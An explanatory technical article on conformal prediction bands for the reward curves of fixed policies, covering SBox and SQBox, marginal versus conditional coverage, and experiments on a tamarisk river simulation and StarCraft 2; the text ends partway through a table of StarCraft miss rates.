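# Conformal prediction intervals for the reward curves of learned policies: what lies beyond marginal coverage

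## What does a conformal interval around a reward curve promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bounds on a model's predictions. It works with any fitted model, good or bad, and uses the model's errors on fresh data to set a margin around each prediction, so that the resulting range contains the true value at a rate the user picks, such as 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. Its textbook uses are single predictions, such as the label of an image. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) applies it to the future behaviour of an autonomous system, and to a decision that someone has to make before the system starts.

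Dietterich and Hostetler give the example of a person who wants a robot to walk across a campus, pick up breakfast at the cafeteria and bring it back. The robot has learned to do this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Whether it succeeds today depends on the weather, the battery, the time of day and any obstacles. Before pressing the GO button, the person would like to know how the trip is likely to go. Dietterich and Hostetler note that most work on trustworthy AI explains behaviour after the fact, which is too late to help the person decide whether to press it.

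A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its action in each state, where a state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The policy is already trained and no longer changes. The starting state is the state in which the person switches the policy on, and the starting distribution, P₀, gives the probability of each starting state. A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state for a fixed number of steps, H. Two rollouts from the same starting state can differ because the world is partly random. At each step the robot receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The reward curve plots the total reward so far against time, and its last point is the final reward, which is the total for the run.

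Dietterich and Hostetler plot such curves for a simulated river network that tamarisk, an invasive tree, has entered. The policy spends a limited budget on killing tamarisks and planting native trees. Actions and invaded stretches of river both cost money, so the curve only goes down. The predicted range over 50 steps is wide when the river starts with five tamarisks and two native trees. It would be narrow and stay near zero if there were no tamarisks at the start. A manager who sees the wide range might borrow money to act harder in the early steps, or might conclude that this river is a poor use of the conservation budget. In *Reinforcement Learning Prediction Intervals with Guaranteed Fidelity*, the slides of a talk on the same work, they list other quantities to forecast besides total reward: the immediate reward, the reward still to come and features of the state.

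### One run or the average run

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the result of one future rollout. A confidence interval for the policy's average return (total reward per rollout) is a range meant to contain a single fixed number, the mean over all the rollouts the policy could produce. The two are easy to confuse because both are given as a lower and an upper limit with a percentage.

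A confidence interval for the mean can be very different from a prediction interval. Suppose a policy earns 100 on half of its rollouts and 0 on the other half. After 10,000 rollouts, a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 49 to 51, and more data will shrink it further, yet no rollout will land in it. A 90% prediction interval has to stretch from 0 to 100 however much data comes in, because the spread comes from the policy's behaviour, not from measurement uncertainty. Someone who will run the policy thousands of times and cares only about the total can reasonably use the confidence interval, but the person waiting for breakfast is sending the robot out once and needs the prediction interval.

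Dietterich and Hostetler knew of no earlier prediction intervals for whole rollouts. Most of the earlier work they found puts bounds on the value function, which is the expected reward from a given state onward. Even-Dar and colleagues did this in 2003 with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. Distributional reinforcement learning comes closer because it models the whole distribution of future reward, which also gives a range. But its quantiles (the values below which a stated share of outcomes falls) are approximations, so the range between two of them, unlike a conformal interval, is not guaranteed to contain the stated share of rollouts.

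### The recipe for a single number

The simplest case is an interval for the final reward alone. A band around the whole curve uses the same calibration, but first requires a way to reduce each curve to one number. The method in general use is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002.

1. Run the policy many times, each time from a fresh starting state sampled from P₀. Record the starting state s and the final reward R of each rollout. Put some of the rollouts aside as a calibration set of size n.
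2. On the other rollouts, fit any predictor f that takes a starting state and returns a guess f(s) at the final reward.
3. For each calibration rollout compute a score, one number saying how badly the rollout disagrees with the prediction made for it. The plainest choice is the absolute error, |R − f(s)|.
4. Choose a miss rate α, the permitted probability that the interval fails; α = 0.1 means 90% coverage. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
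5. For a new starting state s, report the interval from f(s) − q to f(s) + q.

Setting data aside leaves fewer rollouts for training f, which may make the interval wider. Full conformal prediction, from which the split version derives, uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it has to refit the predictor for every candidate value of the outcome. The split version is popular because it avoids this refitting.

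The user can choose almost any score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that a bad score keeps the coverage guarantee but makes the sets less useful. If the scores are random noise, for example, the sets reach the target coverage only by being large. With the absolute error as the score, every starting state gets an interval of the same width. Dividing that error by an estimate of how much rewards vary from the starting state gives wider intervals where the estimate is larger. A user worried only about low rewards can take f(s) − R as the score, which replaces the interval with a lower bound of f(s) − q on the final reward.

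### Why the rank gives the coverage

The new rollout that the person is about to launch also has a score, which is not yet known. The interval contains the new final reward exactly when the rollout's score is at most q, so the interval's coverage is the probability that this score is at most q.

*Recent Advances in Conformal Prediction* (Bach, 2025) gives the argument briefly. The new rollout was generated in the same way as the calibration rollouts, so if no two of the n+1 scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1). The new score is among the k smallest exactly when it is below q, the k-th smallest calibration score, because in both cases fewer than k calibration scores lie below it. The coverage is therefore exactly k/(n+1). Because k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up, the coverage is at least 1−α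 and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1).

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of f or the shape of the reward distribution, and it does not require a large n. A poor predictor produces large scores, which make q large and the interval wide, but coverage stays the same.

With n = 19 calibration scores and α = 0.1, k = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18. The 19 scores divide the number line into 20 gaps, and the new score falls into each gap with probability 1/20. Eighteen of the gaps lie below the 18th smallest score, so the coverage is 18/20, exactly the 90% that the user asked for. If the predictor guesses a final reward of −30 and the 18th smallest score is 7, the interval runs from −37 to −23.

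The "+1" in the formula matters most when there are few calibration rollouts. With ten rollouts and a 90% target, the formula gives the 10th smallest score. Ten of the eleven gaps lie below it, so the coverage is 10/11, about 91%. Without the "+1", the formula would give the 9th smallest score, and the coverage would be 9/11, about 82%.

The smaller the miss rate, the more calibration rollouts a finite interval requires. For α = 0.01 and 98 calibration rollouts, the formula gives position ⌈0.99 × 99⌉ = ⌈98.01⌉ = 99, but there are only 98 scores. A new score exceeds all 98 with probability 1/99, slightly more than the permitted 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues then set q to infinity, so the interval becomes the whole number line, which is valid but useless. With 99 rollouts the position is ⌈0.99 × 100⌉ = 99, the largest score, and the coverage is 99/100. In general, n+1 must be at least 1/α,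 which means 9 calibration rollouts for a 10% miss rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. A better predictor does not lower these minimums. With only the minimum number of rollouts, the interval's width depends on the single worst rollout in the calibration set.

Ties can only raise the coverage, sometimes well above the target. Dietterich and Hostetler saw this in simulated battles in the video game StarCraft 2, where every unit destroyed or lost counted as plus or minus one and many rollouts had identical scores. In several cases, bands meant to contain 90% or 95% of new rollouts contained 98% and were wider than needed. Adding a small amount of random noise to the rewards fixed the problem.

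### What has to stay the same

The step "equally likely to stand in any place" assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration rollouts and the new rollout does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the proof does not require independence. For example, a robot may have a worn wheel whose condition is the same in every calibration run and in the new one. The rollouts then depend on one another through the wheel, but their joint distribution still does not depend on their order, so the guarantee holds. The steps within one rollout can also depend heavily on each other, because the proof compares whole rollouts.

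Dietterich and Hostetler's theorem for policies assumes that each rollout begins in a starting state sampled independently from P₀ and follows the same fixed policy for H steps. These conditions fail if the policy keeps learning after calibration or if the robot is moved to another campus. Less obviously, they also fail if a person calibrates on all kinds of mornings but then presses GO only when it rains, because those rollouts come from a different starting distribution.

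The predictor f must also be chosen without using the calibration rollouts. If f was fitted to them, its errors on them will probably be smaller than its error on the new rollout, and q will be too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a user also loses the guarantee by fitting two predictors on separate data and then keeping the one with the lower error on the calibration set. The safe course is to settle everything about the score before opening the calibration data.

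### Four kinds of coverage

The 18/20 in the example is a probability taken jointly over three random things: the starting state, the rollout from it, and the 19 rollouts in the calibration set. Holding some of these fixed gives other probabilities, which have names in the literature. C(s) denotes the interval reported at starting state s.

- Marginal coverage is P(R ∈ C(s)), the probability of containing the outcome, averaged over starting states, rollouts and calibration sets.
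- Conditional coverage is P(R ∈ C(s) | s = s₀), the same probability given one particular starting state s₀.
- Group coverage is P(R ∈ C(s) | s ∈ G), the same probability given that the starting state belongs to a named group G, such as all rainy mornings.
- Calibration-conditional coverage is P(R ∈ C(s) | calibration set), the coverage obtained with the one calibration set in hand, averaged over starting states and rollouts.

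The coverage guarantees differ only in what they hold fixed. Marginal coverage holds nothing fixed, while each of the others fixes the starting state, its group or the calibration data. The same definitions apply to a band around a reward curve, except that the event is the curve staying inside the band at every step.

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage. For a 90% band, this means that if someone repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with new calibration rollouts and a new starting state from P₀, the reward curve would stay inside the band in at least 90% of the repetitions. The operator would like conditional coverage, but no method can guarantee it in general without further assumptions.

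An example by Angelopoulos and Bates shows that prediction sets can have marginal coverage and still fail for an entire group. In their example, group A makes up 90% of a population and group B the other 10%. Prediction sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B have 90% marginal coverage. Similarly, if 90% of mornings are dry and 10% are rainy, the breakfast robot's 90% interval could fulfil its guarantee and still be wrong every time it rains.

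## How is one band built for a whole curve?

The recipe for the final reward works just as well for the running total at any earlier step. An operator could therefore apply it at each step of a 50-step rollout and join the 50 intervals into a strip. Each interval would contain the reward curve at its step in at least 90% of rollouts. The strip would usually contain the whole curve much less often, because the curve has to stay inside all 50 intervals.

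### Joining separate intervals

The size of the shortfall depends on whether the misses at different steps fall on the same rollouts. If the same 10% of rollouts missed at every step, the strip would still contain 90% of the curves. If the misses were independent across 50 steps, it would contain 0.9⁵⁰ of them, about 1 in 200. Some kinds of dependence leave even fewer curves inside the strip. If there were ten equally likely kinds of rollout, and each left the strip at a different one of ten steps, every interval would have 90% coverage but no curve would stay inside the strip throughout.

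Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, used simulated curves to measure how often pointwise intervals contain a whole curve. They took the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles of 18 curves at every point, joined the ranges into a band, and counted how many new curves stayed inside. On average, 40.9% did when four random numbers determined each curve, but only 4.8% did when each curve had 13 independent random coefficients, each governing a short stretch. Part of the shortfall from 90% comes from estimating quantiles with only 18 curves, but the problem does not depend on small samples. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) reports it for confidence bands around an estimated effect, where eight separate 95% intervals cover the full curve only about 63–68% of the time, close to the 66% expected if the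 intervals were independent.

The standard repair is the Bonferroni correction, which splits the permitted miss rate among the steps. For a 90% band over 50 steps, each interval gets a miss rate of 10%/50 = 0.2%. The probability of a miss somewhere is at most the sum of the 50 probabilities, which is 10%. This limit holds however the misses depend on one another, although Dietterich and Hostetler write that the correction assumes independence. When misses are independent, the correction wastes very little, since the band would still reach 90% if each interval had a miss rate of 0.21% instead of 0.2%.

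Bonferroni makes the intervals wider than necessary when the values at different steps move together. *Max-Rank* (2023) gives the extreme case of five perfectly correlated quantities. All five intervals miss at once or not at all, so each could keep the full 10% miss rate, but Bonferroni cuts each rate to 2%, which widens every interval.

The correction also needs much more data. A miss rate of 0.2% requires at least 499 calibration rollouts for a finite interval, compared with 9 for a single 90% interval. For a 99% band over 50 steps, the minimum is 4,999. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) gives the same kind of condition for effects measured at H dates. With fewer than H/α units, the Bonferroni band is the whole number line at every date. The paper instead gives each unit one score for its whole path, as Dietterich and Hostetler do for reward curves.

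### One score for the whole curve

The first method, SBox (Scaled Box), ignores the starting state. It takes curves from one distribution and returns a single band for the next curve. A curve's score is its largest deviation from the average curve, measured in standard deviations.

SBox uses the first m of n curves to estimate the mean μₜ and the standard deviation σₜ at every step t. If a standard deviation is zero, the smallest nonzero one replaces it. Each of the remaining n − m curves then gets the score

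c = maxₜ |bₜ − μₜ| / σₜ,

where bₜ is the height of the curve at step t. From here on the recipe is the familiar one. SBox takes the score at the usual rank among these n − m, calls it β, and reports the band from μₜ − βσₜ to μₜ + βσₜ.

In a three-step example, the means are −2, −10 and −20 and the standard deviations are 1, 4 and 5. A calibration curve that runs through −3, −18 and −24 deviates by 1, 2 and 0.8 standard deviations, so its score is 2. If β is 2.5, the band runs from −4.5 to 0.5 at the first step, from −20 to 0 at the second and from −32.5 to −7.5 at the third.

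The score is the largest deviation, so it is at most β exactly when the curve stays within β at every step. The rank argument therefore gives the probability that the whole curve stays inside the band. This argument does not depend on the number of steps, so nine calibration curves are enough for a finite 90% band over 5 steps or 500. A longer curve has more chances to stray, which raises the scores and widens the band by an amount that depends on the calibration curves.

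Standardising matters because totals usually differ little early in a rollout but may differ a lot by step 50. A band of constant width that is wide enough for step 50 would be far too wide at step 1. Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2013), in *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data*, had already noted that a band based on the largest unscaled value is valid but usually too wide to be much use. They instead approximated each curve by a few basis functions, such as waves of different frequencies, and scored it by how densely other curves lay around it. Their guarantee therefore covers only the approximation, whereas an operator wants one that covers the curve itself.

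Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed the largest-deviation band at the same time as Dietterich and Hostetler and studied the scaling in more detail. In one of their examples, a 90% band scaled by the standard deviation contained about 98% of new curves at each single point. The pointwise figure is higher because a curve counts as covered only if it stays inside the band at every point. Their preferred scale drops the most extreme training curves and uses the largest remaining deviation at each point. As the data grow, the resulting band is on average no wider than the constant-width band. Scaling by the standard deviation has no such guarantee and is more sensitive to outliers.

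A more elaborate scale can also make bands wider. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) calibrates the largest scaled error over 96 steps of a time-series forecast. Bands with a constant scale contained 88.3–89.5% of whole trajectories, against a target of 90%. Bands with a scale taken from the model's candidate forecasts contained 90.0–90.2% but were 17–21% wider. Successive stretches of a time series are not exchangeable, so neither kind of band has the full guarantee.

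To compare SBox with Bonferroni, Dietterich and Hostetler drew 2,000 points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution in which every pair of dimensions had the same correlation. Each point represents a ten-step curve. They estimated means and standard deviations from 50 points, calibrated on the other 1,950, measured coverage on 5,000 new points and repeated this 100 times. The average coverage of SBox was within 0.1 percentage points of every target. At correlation 0, the Bonferroni bands did about equally well. At correlation 0.9 and α = 0.2, they were 33% wider than the SBox bands, and in 80% of the repetitions they contained at least 93.7% of the new points, although the target was 80%. At α = 0.01 (the paper has 0.99, evidently a misprint), they were 16% wider.

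A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for some pairs of steps on a reward curve, because each total includes all the earlier rewards. If rewards were independent from step to step and equally variable, the totals at steps 40 and 50 would have a correlation of 0.89, and those at steps 10 and 50 a correlation of 0.45. Bonferroni would therefore probably make bands for reward curves wider than necessary too, but the 33% figure comes from the simulation, and Dietterich and Hostetler did not run Bonferroni on their two policies.

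Other methods use the dependence between steps more directly. *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025) lists copulas and ellipsoids, along with stricter levels for each step. A copula is a function that describes how the errors at different steps depend on one another. In *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Sun and Yu (2022) use one to choose the limits for all steps jointly. They prove a finite-sample guarantee and report better calibrated and more efficient intervals than existing methods on four datasets.

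An ellipsoid can follow the correlations closely, but it is not a band. Whether a value at step 30 falls inside it depends on the values at the other steps, so nobody can check a curve against it by looking at a plot. Diquigiovanni and colleagues insist on bands for this reason, and an operator watching a robot also needs an upper and a lower line.

### Quantile regression with a correction

SBox gives every rollout the same band. In the tamarisk problem, a river with no tamarisks gets the same forecast as a river full of them. To make the band depend on the starting state, Dietterich and Hostetler build on conformalized quantile regression, which *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduced for predicting single numbers.

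Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome for a given input, while quantile regression estimates a quantile of the outcomes. One way to do this is to penalise errors unequally. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome is above the guess and 0.05 for each unit by which it is below. The guess with the lowest average penalty has 95% of the outcomes below it. The 5% and 95% quantiles together form a 90% interval, which is wide for inputs with scattered outcomes and narrow for the rest.

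The estimated quantiles have no finite-sample guarantee. In the experiments of Romano and colleagues, intervals from neural networks contained 88.5% of outcomes on average instead of 90%, and they cite other work in which coverage fell from a target of 95% to well below 50%. Their remedy is to calibrate the interval as a whole. The score of a calibration example with input x and outcome y is

max{q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x)},

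where q_lo and q_hi are the estimated lower and upper quantiles. The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. For an interval from −40 to −20, an outcome of −43 scores 3 and an outcome of −25 scores −5. The usual rank picks one of the sorted scores, and the method moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount. If the chosen score is negative, the ends move inwards, so the correction also repairs intervals that are too wide.

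Across eleven datasets, with outcomes rescaled to a common size, the corrected intervals averaged 1.40 in length with neural networks and 1.41 with random forests. Standard split conformal prediction with the same models averaged 2.16 and 2.24. Dividing the errors by an estimate of their spread reduced these to 1.81 and 1.82. Romano and colleagues explain that the spread is estimated from training errors, which fitting has already made small. Part of the corrected intervals' gain comes from tuning the quantile levels, which the other methods do not have.

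### SQBox

SQBox (Scaled Quantile Box) uses quantile regressions to build an inner band that depends on the starting state, and uses SBox to set the margin around it. The procedure has six steps.

1. Divide the rollouts into three parts. On the first part, fit a quantile forest for each time step t. It takes the starting state s and returns a lower quantile q_lo,t(s) and an upper quantile q_hi,t(s) of the running total. These limits form the inner band, with miss rate α′ at each step.
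2. For every other rollout, compute the exceedance at each step. This is the distance by which the curve lies outside the inner band, or zero if it lies inside: xₜ = max{0, q_lo,t(s) − bₜ, bₜ − q_hi,t(s)}.
3. On the second part, compute the typical size σₜ of the exceedance at each step, as the square root of the mean squared exceedance.
4. On the third part, the calibration set, divide each exceedance by σₜ. The score of a rollout is the largest of these ratios over time.
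5. Take the calibration score at the usual rank for miss rate α and call it β.
6. For a new starting state s, report the band from q_lo,t(s) − βσₜ to q_hi,t(s) + βσₜ.

A quantile forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the starting states into groups, called leaves, using questions such as "more than three tamarisks?". For a new starting state, the forest pools the training outcomes from the leaves that state falls into and computes the quantiles from the pool. Dietterich and Hostetler used 1,000 trees with at least 20 rollouts in every leaf, so with 250 training rollouts, a tree can sort starting states into at most 12 groups.

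SQBox cuts the exceedances off at zero, so a curve deep inside the inner band gets the same score as one barely inside it. As a result, SQBox can only widen the inner band, while conformalized quantile regression can also narrow an interval that starts too wide. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), which forecasts patients' brain volumes, calibration widened the bands of three methods that covered too little and narrowed those of two others.

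Dietterich and Hostetler therefore recommend starting with an inner band that is too narrow, by choosing α′ larger than α. In early trials with α′ = α, many exceedances were zero and the estimates of σₜ were poor. In the main experiments they set α′ = 0.2 throughout, including when α was 0.2. An inner band that is right 80% of the time at each step usually contains far fewer than 80% of whole curves, which makes equal values less of a problem.

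A band can cover several quantities at once, such as reward and battery charge, if the score is the largest scaled exceedance over all quantities and all steps. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021), a companion to the work of Diquigiovanni and colleagues, does this for several curves in general. When a forecast must hold over an entire horizon, *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends calibrating whole paths around predicted quantile curves, the same approach as SQBox but in another field. Without a fixed horizon, the guarantee is weaker. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) treats policies that run forever, but its intervals are for the return, a single number, and their coverage holds only in the limit of large samples.

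### What depends on the starting state

The band runs from q_lo,t(s) − βσₜ to q_hi,t(s) + βσₜ at each time step t. Only the two quantiles depend on the starting state s. The margin βσₜ can change from one time step to the next, but it is the same for all starting states.

Suppose the inner band at step 30 runs from −45 to −20 for a river badly invaded by tamarisks and from −3 to 0 for a river without them. If σ₃₀ = 2 and β = 2.5, the margin is 5 for both. The invaded river's final range is moderately wider, from −50 to −15. The clean river's final range is −8 to 5, more than four times as wide as its inner range, and the part above zero is impossible because every reward in this problem is a cost.

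An operator can trim such a band without losing coverage. Tamarisk totals start at or below zero and never rise, so the upper limit at each step can drop to zero or the lowest upper limit so far, whichever is lower. Likewise, the lower limit can rise to the highest lower limit at any later step. Every possible curve inside the old band is also inside the trimmed one. Trimming also removes some of the raggedness that Dietterich and Hostetler observed, which occurs because a separate forest predicts each step. They suggest regression methods that predict the quantiles of the whole curve at once.

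They call the band semi-conditional because its shape depends on the starting state, while its guarantee is marginal and may not hold for a particular starting state. How close the band comes to conditional coverage depends largely on the forests. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that more accurate quantile estimates improve conditional coverage in conformalized quantile regression. If the forests estimated the quantiles at each step exactly, the shared margin would only have to turn 50 separate intervals into a band. The margin could still be too large for one starting state and too small for another, because curves from one state may leave their intervals at neighboring steps and curves from another at scattered steps. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) pursues conditional validity for whole future trajectories of a time series, with a horizon that may grow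 with the sample size.

### The two test problems

The tamarisk problem is a simplified river network with seven stretches, arranged like a family tree. Each stretch is empty, invaded by a tamarisk or occupied by a native tree. At the start, these three conditions are equally likely in every stretch, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible starting states. At each of 50 steps, the policy can kill a tamarisk, plant a native tree, do both or do nothing in each stretch, within its budget. It follows rules in a fixed order of priority. The first two are to plant native trees in empty stretches in the middle of the network, then to kill tamarisks at the top, where seeds spread best from.

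In the StarCraft 2 problem, a blue team of 5 to 20 units attacks a red team of 5 to 10, and a rollout lasts 57 steps. At step 14 the red team receives up to 15 more units. The number is random and cannot be known from the starting state, so even a perfect predictor would need a wide band.

Neither policy came from reinforcement learning. One follows hand-written rules, and the other orders all blue units to advance and lets the game's built-in logic control the fighting. The guarantee holds for any fixed policy, including a learned one, but these experiments do not test whether quantile forests predict a learned policy's rewards equally well.

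For each problem, Dietterich and Hostetler used 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rollouts for training and the same number for calibration. They combined these four sizes with miss rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, for a total of 16 settings, and measured coverage on 5,000 test rollouts. In the tamarisk experiments, they used the first 100 calibration rollouts to estimate σₜ, which left 150 scores for choosing β in the smallest setting. Bonferroni over 50 steps would have required at least 249 scores for a finite band, even at a 20% miss rate.

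SQBoxCI is a variant of SQBox with an extra safety margin. Three tamarisk rollouts show how its bands vary with the starting state.

- With one tamarisk and six native trees, the band correctly predicted a low total cost.
- With four tamarisks and three native trees, the band was wide. Two tamarisks died and native seedlings replaced them, so the policy had to clear only two stretches instead of four.
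- With six tamarisks and one native tree, the band allowed for still higher costs, and the curve left it anyway. Six native trees died and tamarisks took their places, and one stretch needed four treatments.

In StarCraft the bands varied less. The band ran from −6 to +12 for a battle of 6 blue units against 5 red ones, and from −6 to +14 for one of 18 against 6.

### Coverage and width

Raw quantile regression, with α′ = α and no correction, missed the target in all 16 settings of both problems. Even perfect forests would usually give bands that contain too few whole curves, because the forests are fitted for the right coverage at each step separately.

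SQBox reached the target in all 16 tamarisk settings and 6 of the 16 StarCraft settings. In their talk slides, Dietterich and Hostetler report slightly different StarCraft counts, with 2 successes for raw quantile regression and 5 for the method that became SQBox.

A setting counts as having reached the target if the upper end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval for its coverage lies above the target. This criterion is lenient, since with 5,000 test rollouts, a 90% band that contained only 89.1% of the test curves would pass. The 16 tamarisk successes therefore showed no clear shortfall, and the ten StarCraft failures had shortfalls too large to attribute to chance in the test sample.

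The failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees 90% coverage on average over calibration sets. Each setting was tested with only one calibration set, which may happen to contain too many easy rollouts. The 16 settings of a problem also share a pool of rollouts, so one unlucky draw can affect several settings. SQBoxCI, which includes a safety margin for such draws, passed in all 16 StarCraft settings, but even there the failure rate for some starting states was far above the permitted rate.

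The bands became wider as α fell from 20% to 1%. The inner band stayed at α′ = 0.2, so the whole increase came from the shared margin, β. This margin grew rapidly in the tamarisk problem and much less in StarCraft, a difference that Dietterich and Hostetler attribute to the battles being less random. A shared margin serves an operator with an easy starting state poorly. At α = 1%, β has to be large enough to cover nearly the worst tamarisk rollouts in the calibration set, and a river with no tamarisks gets the same β as a river with seven.

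More data made the bands tighter. Larger training sets let the forests separate the starting states more finely, and larger calibration sets allow a finer choice of β. With 150 scores and α = 1%, the worst calibration rollout determines the width of every band. Dietterich and Hostetler conclude that reasonably tight bands require at least 500 rollouts.

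## When does a band that is right on average mislead?

Dietterich and Hostetler raise the main objection to their own bands: as with the breakfast robot in the rain, a 90% band may fail every time in a region that holds a tenth of the starting states. In a larger region the guarantee does set a limit. A miss that begins in a region G counts towards the overall miss rate, so the probability of starting in G and then missing is at most α. Dividing by the probability of starting in G gives

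P(miss | s ∈ G) ≤ α / P₀(G).

With α = 0.1, the miss rate can be at most 20% in a region that holds half of the starting states, and at most 50% in one that holds a fifth. In a region that holds a tenth or less, the guarantee doesn't limit the miss rate. These figures, like the guarantee itself, are averages over calibration sets.

A band that is right on average can mislead without failing completely on any group of starting states. Suppose 80% of starting states are easy and the band contains 98% of their curves, while the other 20% are hard and the band contains only 58%. The average coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, but the risk of a miss from a hard state is 42%, more than four times the stated 10%.

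An interval of constant width can easily produce this split. Suppose the errors in the predicted final reward are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 for easy states and 29 for hard ones. An interval that reaches 23.3 to either side of the prediction then contains 98% of the easy outcomes and 58% of the hard ones. To contain 90% of each group, it would have to reach 16.4 to either side for easy states and 47.7 for hard ones. The constant interval is therefore about 40% wider than necessary for easy states and about half as wide as necessary for hard ones. SQBox reduces the problem to the extent that its forests identify hard states, but it adds the same margin to every inner band.

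Average coverage is enough for some users. A company that sends out 1,000 robots from starting states drawn from P₀ can expect about 100 misses, and if every miss is equally harmful, it doesn't matter which robots they affect. But Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that many applications need predictions that are valid for a given individual, not just on average over a population. Someone running one robot on one morning needs that kind of prediction.

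### Launching only when the forecast looks good

Operators use the forecast to decide whether to launch, so few would launch from every starting state. An operator who presses GO only when the band looks favourable has in effect chosen a region G, the set of starting states that pass this rule, and the inequality above applies to G. If one starting state in five passes, up to half of the launches could have reward curves that leave the band while the 90% guarantee still holds.

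Such a rule also tends to pick out the predictor's mistakes. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every morning is equally good for the robot and the predictor's guesses differ only because of its own errors. The guesses and the rewards each scatter around the true average reward with a standard deviation of 5. With plenty of calibration data, the 90% interval extends 11.6 to either side of the guess. If the person launches only on the tenth of mornings with the highest guesses, the interval misses about 29% of the time, nearly always because the reward falls below the lower limit. The effect is weaker for a better predictor, because error accounts for less of the difference between its guesses.

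Prediction sets of labels can mislead in the same way. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* notes that when the stated coverage is 90%, people will assume that a set with a single label is right at least 90% of the time. But the guarantee is for sets of all sizes taken together, so single-label sets can be right much less often.

Selection-conditional methods calibrate for the cases that the operator picks. This is simple if the selection rule depends only on the starting state and the operator fixed it before opening the calibration data. The operator discards every calibration rollout whose starting state fails the rule and takes the usual rank among the rest. The remaining rollouts and the new one are exchangeable, so on average at least 90% of launches that pass the rule stay inside the band. However, this leaves less calibration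 data. If one state in ten passes, only about 200 of 2,000 calibration rollouts remain.

A rule that depends on the finished band is harder to handle. The band's margin depends on the calibration scores, so discarding rollouts by such a rule would break exchangeability. *Confidence on the Focal* (Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren, 2024) deals with this case by swapping each calibration example with the new one and checking whether the rule would then have picked the calibration example. The method calibrates only on the examples that pass. The new outcome is not yet known, so the method may have to repeat this check for different candidate outcomes, though many common rules have shortcuts.

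Jin and Ren's coverage guarantee is still an average, but over the selected cases, and it holds only for the rule that the user supplied. The interval can become infinite if few calibration examples pass the check. The guarantee also doesn't apply when an operator decides by intuition after looking at the band and the conditions outside, because the operator has no rule to supply.

### Where the misses fell

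Dietterich and Hostetler looked for clusters of misses in both their test problems. They used 90% bands from SQBoxCI, the variant with an extra safety margin, with 2,000 rollouts for training and 2,000 for calibration. They then grouped the test rollouts by starting condition and computed the miss rate for each group.

For the tamarisk problem, each of the 36 cells is a combination of a number of tamarisks and a number of native trees. Dietterich and Hostetler ran an exact binomial test in each cell. The test flags a cell if a true miss rate of 10% would produce at least as many misses as they observed with a probability below 5%. It flagged two cells. Chance alone would account for nearly that many, since 36 tests at the 5% level produce up to 1.8 false alarms on average.

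One flagged cell contains the rivers that start with two tamarisks and two native trees. Its miss rate is only 12.8%, but the starting distribution puts about 480 of the 5,000 test rollouts there, enough for the test to detect a small excess. Rivers that start with six tamarisks and one native tree have a higher miss rate, 18.8%, but the test did not flag them. That cell should have about 16 rollouts, so the rate probably represents only three misses.

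The other flagged cell is the river with native trees in all seven stretches. Its miss rate is 100%, based on three rollouts. Dietterich and Hostetler say the band may be too tight there but add that three is a very small sample. Three rollouts are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and its 95% lower confidence limit is only 37%, but they give better evidence that the rate exceeds 10%. If the true rate were 10%, three misses out of three would happen one time in a thousand, which is unusual even among 36 tests.

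So the failure is probably real, though it concerns one starting state in 2,187. A likely cause is that the 2,000 training rollouts include only about one from this state, while each leaf of the forest must hold at least 20. The forest therefore forecasts the all-native river from rivers in worse condition. In that case the actual costs would have fallen below the band, which is good for the manager, but Dietterich and Hostetler do not say whether the curves left the band from above or below.

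They conclude that there is very little evidence of local clusters, and that the bands approximate fully conditional ones well in this problem. The first conclusion seems right, but the second goes too far, because they tested only for too many misses, not too few. About 290 test rollouts should have started without tamarisks but with at least one empty stretch. The table implies about one miss among them, whereas a conditional 90% band would have had about 29. The shared margin makes the band much too wide for these rivers, which is an error on the safe side.

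In StarCraft the misses do cluster. The table has 96 cells, one for each combination of 5 to 20 Blue units and 5 to 10 Red units. Its miss rates for the largest Blue teams are below, in bold where Blue outnumbers Red by 10 or more.

| Red units | 15 Blue | 16 Blue | 17 Blue | 18 Blue | 19 Blue | 20 Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **5.4%** | **19.0%** | **15.9%** | **20.5%** | **4.2%** | **12.1%** |
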